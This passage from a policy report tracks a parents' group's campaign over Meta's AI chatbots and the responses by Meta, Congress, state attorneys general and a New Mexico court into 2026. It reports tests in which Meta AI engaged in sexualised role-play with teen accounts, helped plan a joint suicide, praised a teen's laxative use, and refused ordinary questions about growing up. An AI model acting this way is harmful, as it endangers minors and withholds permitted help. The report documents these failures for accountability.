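Nine days later the council again focused on Meta alone, mainly over virtual reality. On 9 September two former Meta employees, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, had testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta’s AI Chatbot*. They said Meta had knowingly suppressed research on child safety. The day before their testimony, the Washington Post had described internal documents from whistleblowers who alleged that Meta's lawyers had interfered with such research to preserve "plausible deniability".

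The Parents Television and Media Council's *Meta KNEW of Potential Harms to Children* (2025) cites this testimony alongside older reports, most of which had already appeared in Henson's Daily Wire piece in May. One addition was a May 2022 test by the campaign group SumOfUs, whose researchers found virtual groping and gang rape on Meta's Horizon Worlds and Horizon Venues and said children could easily get in.

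The post carelessly describes a 2017 BBC investigation as being about "Meta's Virtual Reality headsets", although Henson had written in May that the BBC's findings came years before Meta released its first headset. The two accounts contradict each other, which is a reason to check what the post says about the other reports.

On chatbots, the post quotes only the Journal's April tests. It doesn't mention Reuters or the Content Risk Standards, although that document showed what Meta's lawyers and policy staff had approved and would have supported the heading "Meta KNEW" better than outsiders' tests. The post repeats Henson's mistaken claim about default content filters and ends by asking supporters to help get KOSA passed that year.

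The testimony has some bearing on chatbots, though the council did not draw the connection. Much of Meta's defence in April consisted of its own statistics. If its lawyers had shaped virtual reality research to avoid awkward findings, outsiders would have less reason to accept a figure such as 0.02% without seeing how Meta calculated it. That is an argument for the independent audits KOSA would have required of large platforms, though an indirect one, since the allegations concerned a different product.

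### The bankruptcy

The post appears to have been the council's last statement on Meta's chatbots. Three weeks later, on 3 October 2025, the council filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 7 of US bankruptcy law, under which a trustee sells an organisation's assets and divides the money among its creditors. The filing lists assets of $91,874 and liabilities of $284,823, so creditors could expect at most about 32 cents on the dollar, before the costs of the case. The debts included staff salaries, insurance payments and credit card bills, James reports. The court notified 26 creditors and set a meeting for 5 November, according to *Parent Television Council, Who Criticized WWE In 2000s, Files For Bankruptcy* (Thomas, 2025).

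The council did not announce its closure. RBR's *‘Protecting Children’ From Digital, TV Dangers Won’t Continue For Parents Council* reports that a week after the filing, the council's website still had no notice of it, and an email to its president, Jon Yasuda, brought an automatic reply that he no longer worked there. Winter, who had retired three years earlier, told James that "it came down to money" and that raising it was a slog. Annual donations had fallen by two-thirds between 2007 and 2023. The council owed its staff their salaries, which usually means an organisation has been in trouble for some time, so it was probably already short of money when it issued its September appeals. That may be why they were brief and relied heavily on other people's work.

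The bankruptcy ended the council's campaign after five months, with KOSA still not law. Senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to bar companion chatbots for minors, later in October, so the council never had to choose between that bill and KOSA. Its closure probably made little difference to either bill, because larger groups were already pressing for both KOSA and limits on companion chatbots. Winter said other organisations would have to carry on the work.

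## What Meta, Congress and the authorities did (May 2025 to December 2026)

The council made or signed six demands between May and September 2025. The Senate met one of them in full when it removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The others had more mixed results:

| Demand | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Halt Meta's chatbot until it has safeguards | 6 May 2025 | Meta kept it running and added safeguards in stages |
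| No companion chatbots for minors (joint letter) | 7 May 2025 | Meta paused teens' access to AI characters in early 2026 |
| No companions that simulate minors, even for adults (joint letter) | 7 May 2025 | A judge ordered a similar ban in New Mexico in August 2026; Meta said it would appeal |
| Pass KOSA | 6 May 2025, then repeatedly | Out of committee in March 2026, stalled in late August |
| No moratorium on state AI laws | 28 June 2025 | The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 |
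| "Stringent safeguards" on all AI products open to children | 3 September 2025 | The GUARD Act, which covers only part of this, was awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026 |

Meta did not mention the council when it announced new safeguards. Neither did the senators who introduced the GUARD Act, the attorneys general who wrote to Meta, or the New Mexico judge in his order on chatbots. Those who said what had prompted them to act mostly cited press reports and bereaved parents.

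### Meta's first changes and the tests of September 2025

In late August 2025, about two weeks after Reuters published the leaked rules, Meta began training its chatbots not to have romantic or sexualised conversations with teens or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). The chatbots were supposed to direct teens who raised these topics to professional help. Meta also blocked teens' access to AI characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", leaving them only characters for education and creativity. Its spokesperson Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

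Removing a character is more dependable than training the model, because teens can no longer open the character. Training only makes some replies less likely, and a model can still fail in conversations unlike its training examples. Teens also kept access to Meta AI, which in April had played a 24-year-old man on a date when a ParentsTogether researcher asked it to.

Shortly before these changes, Common Sense Media and a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine had tested Meta AI using accounts modelled on teens. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told senators that only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate crisis response, even when the prompts clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Common Sense Media also found that Meta AI helped to plan a joint suicide and that its memory feature brought up self-harm again in later conversations, but that it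 refused ordinary questions about friendship and growing up. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and corroborated many of the results. The one-in-five figure is based on the testers' prompts, not on what teens usually write, and Torney didn't say how many conversations it covers.

The testers tested Meta AI again on 12 September, two weeks after Meta's changes. A tester using a 14-year-old's account praised a laxative, and the chatbot replied that it was glad she had found something that worked. When she said she was telling all her friends, it called that nice. The new training was supposed to cover eating disorders, but the tester never used the term, and the chatbot missed her hint.

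The evidence on sexual conversations is weaker. Torney testified that the problem of sexual role-play with teen accounts "has not been fixed". His example was a tester who told Meta AI about sexual contact with a teacher. The chatbot kept asking curious questions and never suggested telling a trusted adult. That is a serious failure, but it isn't role-play, and Torney didn't say when the exchange took place, so his testimony doesn't show whether the August ban on romance was working.

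Torney also explained why safeguards weaken in long conversations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a growing conversation can push out its written safety instructions. Training changes the model itself, so its effects don't drop out in the same way, which is one reason to train a model to refuse instead of only instructing it to.

### Parental controls and the pause on AI characters

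In October 2025 Meta adopted a film-based standard for its AI's replies to teens. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that the AI should not give teens replies that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta added a note that the association neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. Film ratings are an awkward guide for chatbots, because a love story that is suitable for a 13-year-old to watch may not be suitable for a 13-year-old to take part in.

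On 17 October Mosseri and Wang also announced controls for parents, due early the next year. Parents would be able to:

- turn off their teen's one-on-one chats with AI characters
- block particular characters
- see the topics their teen discussed with the characters and with Meta AI

Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, although Torney had complained about this a month earlier. They therefore could not impose the halt the council had demanded in May, even for a single child.

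On 23 January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta announced that teens everywhere would lose access to the characters in the coming weeks, until it had built a new version. The pause covered users who had given a teen's birthday and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teens. This was better than the April 2025 restrictions, which users could evade by giving a false birth date, though Meta did not say how accurate the software was.

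The pause gave the signatories of the Fairplay letter much of what they had asked for. Meta said it was temporary and attributed it to product development. The timing suggests another motive, though this is only a guess. New Mexico's attorney general was about to take Meta to trial over child safety, and the company's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). Meta appears not to have restored teens' access by December 2026.

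In April 2026 Meta gave parents a tab showing the topics their teen had discussed with Meta AI on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. According to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*, the tab shows labels such as "School" and "Fitness" but no transcripts. In *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, Hutchinson (2026) reported on 5 October that Meta had extended this feature to the separate Meta AI app, more than 17 months after launching the app.

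Withholding transcripts protects a teen's privacy, but a parent can't tell from a topic label whether the chatbot flirted. In July Meta also began alerting parents when a teen's conversation with Meta AI suggested suicide or self-harm. Meta says in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it will send an alert even when the teen's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts that some will be false alarms. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, who had pushed for the alerts, praised the balance Meta had struck. His organisation had also written Meta's parent guide, which, like the new alerts, did not cover romantic role-play.

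All these tools work only for parents who have set up supervision. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of American teens under supervision more than doubled in a year. It gives no total, so the starting number could have been very small.

### Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. The day after Reuters reported on the leaked rules, Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled harm to children and whether the company had misled the public about its safeguards. He gave Meta until 19 September to hand over:

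- every draft and version of the Content Risk Standards
- its methods for detecting and blocking romantic exchanges with minors, including what it did when it didn't know a user's age
- safety reviews and incident reports
- draft statements to users, regulators and Congress
- documents showing who had decided to change the standards, when and why

The drafts would have been the most useful. Stone had called the passages on children an error, and the drafts would have shown whether someone had added them deliberately and whether any reviewer had objected.

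The subcommittee held its hearing on 16 September. Three parents testified about what had happened to their children after the children used chatbots, and Torney presented his organisation's tests. Senator Josh Hawley's office reported in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that Zuckerberg had turned down an invitation to testify. On 18 September Hawley widened the inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and gave them and Meta until 17 October to produce documents.

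It is unclear what documents Meta produced. Hawley's next announcement on chatbots, 11 days after the second deadline, was a bill, and his office's statement did not mention any documents from the company. The public learned more about Zuckerberg's part in the decisions from internal messages that came out in New Mexico's lawsuit in January 2026.

### KOSA and the GUARD Act

Congress moved slowly on KOSA, the council's most persistent demand. Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, reported in late August that the bill had come out of committee in March 2026 and then stalled again. Fairplay was still asking for a floor vote and said that more than three-quarters of senators supported the bill, but the House had been the obstacle in 2024.

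The GUARD Act passed its committee without opposition. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it on 28 October 2025 with Blumenthal, KOSA's co-sponsor, and other senators from both parties. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), the bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime for a company to knowingly offer minors a companion that solicits or produces sexual content.

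This last provision deals directly with what the Journal found. KOSA's definition of sexual exploitation probably doesn't cover a written scene between a teen and a chatbot, but the GUARD Act would apply if the chatbot counts as a companion. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* describes the bill as covering chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Most of Meta's AI characters would fit, but Meta could argue that Meta AI is an assistant, designed for other purposes. Torney's definition of a companion would close this gap, because it includes any general chatbot that people use for emotional support.

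The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, after more than 400 parents wrote in support. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says it would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring criminal cases. States could also pass their own protections, a freedom Henson had defended when she opposed the moratorium. In late June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote. A separate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, came out of committee in early August, which could leave senators with rival bills to reconcile.

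ITIF, a think tank that works on technology policy, opposes the GUARD Act for several reasons:

- **Speech.** The ban would restrict a wide range of speech and would not be neutral about content, so ITIF expects courts to strike it down.
- **Privacy.** Accurate age checks such as ID scans affect adults as well as minors, and teens can often get round the others. (Gioino mentions children drawing on facial hair to fool age-estimation software.)
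- **Parental choice.** Parents could not consent to their child's use of a companion, and the same ban would apply to a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old.

The free speech objection is strong against the general ban, which would also take away a chatbot that helps a shy teenager practise conversation. American law has long allowed limits on sexual material for minors, so the objection is much weaker against the provision on sexual content, which Congress could pass separately.

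ITIF would prefer better parental controls and more openness about what AI companions say. But most parents of teens who use chatbots don't know their teens use them, which is a problem for these controls as it is for KOSA's parental tools.

The sponsors mainly replied that companies no longer deserved trust. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Blumenthal told the committee. This fairly answers ITIF's proposal, which leaves much to the companies, but not the objections about speech and privacy. Some of the sponsors' evidence was also imprecise. Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. A survey that Torney cited found that 72% of teens had used an AI companion, which doesn't show that they used it in place of friends.

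### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State officials acted before Congress did, though at first only by letter. In their May 2025 letter, officials from 28 states asked Meta six questions, which the Idaho Attorney General's office lists in full. Among other things, they asked whether chatbots that claimed to be under 18 could still take part in sexual role-play, and whether Meta meant to stop it.

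Three months later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They referred to the letter sent in May but not to any reply from Meta (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They said that the conduct in the leaked rules "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws" and that a machine's involvement did not excuse it, but they named no statute. Grooming laws generally concern a person's intent, so a prosecutor would probably have to prove what people at Meta knew. The leaked document would help, since it records who approved the rules.

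The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and other companies. An FTC inquiry can force companies to disclose how they test and monitor their chatbots, but it doesn't by itself require them to change anything. Engadget mentioned both investigations in January 2026 but reported no results.

### The New Mexico order

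The most specific restriction came from a state court. New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023 over children's safety on its platforms. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. That verdict concerned what Meta had told young users about its platforms, not its chatbots in particular. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots for sexual interactions.

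On 6 August Biedscheid ruled against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires the company to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18. Meta must also stop adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. These requirements meet much of what the Fairplay letter demanded on sexual content, though minors may still use companions for other purposes.

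Biedscheid noted that Meta had described at length how teens got round its safety tools, yet had reacted with "exasperated surprise" when they misused its chatbots. He considered such misuse not just foreseeable but to be expected. On this view, Meta's complaint that the Journal's conversations were "manufactured" has little force. Even if a tester or a teenager sets out to provoke the chatbot, a company that knows teens will try has to plan for it.

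The order has large gaps. Biedscheid limited his remedies to New Mexico users of Facebook and Instagram, so they do not reach Meta AI on WhatsApp and seem not to reach the separate Meta AI app. He also refused to appoint a monitor, so the state must find violations itself and return to court. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the company has no deadline for introducing the measures. Because no filter stops every romantic reply, Meta could be sure of complying only by closing its chatbots to minors in the state.

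The order may also be challenged on free speech grounds. Biedscheid declined to restrict infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms, partly because of the First Amendment. In the passage on chatbots, he did not discuss whether their replies are protected speech, although his order directly limits what they can write. Meta said it would appeal, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026). It had not yet appealed in late August, when Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs* reported that Meta's lawyers had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to delay payment during the appeal.

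Later that month Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general for up to $18 billion over ten years. The court entered the settlement on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The settlement limits teens to two hours a day by default and requires stronger age verification. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino that it lacks his state's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations. The other states had sued in October 2023 over features that encourage compulsive use, well before the reports about chatbots, but that timing can't fully explain the omission because New Mexico sued only six weeks later.

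The age checks could still help by identifying more teens, because Meta's August 2025 training changes and its pause on AI characters protect only users it recognises as teens. Meanwhile, Torrez was drafting a state law on AI chatbots, which would give New Mexico a separate basis for restrictions if Meta won its appeal.
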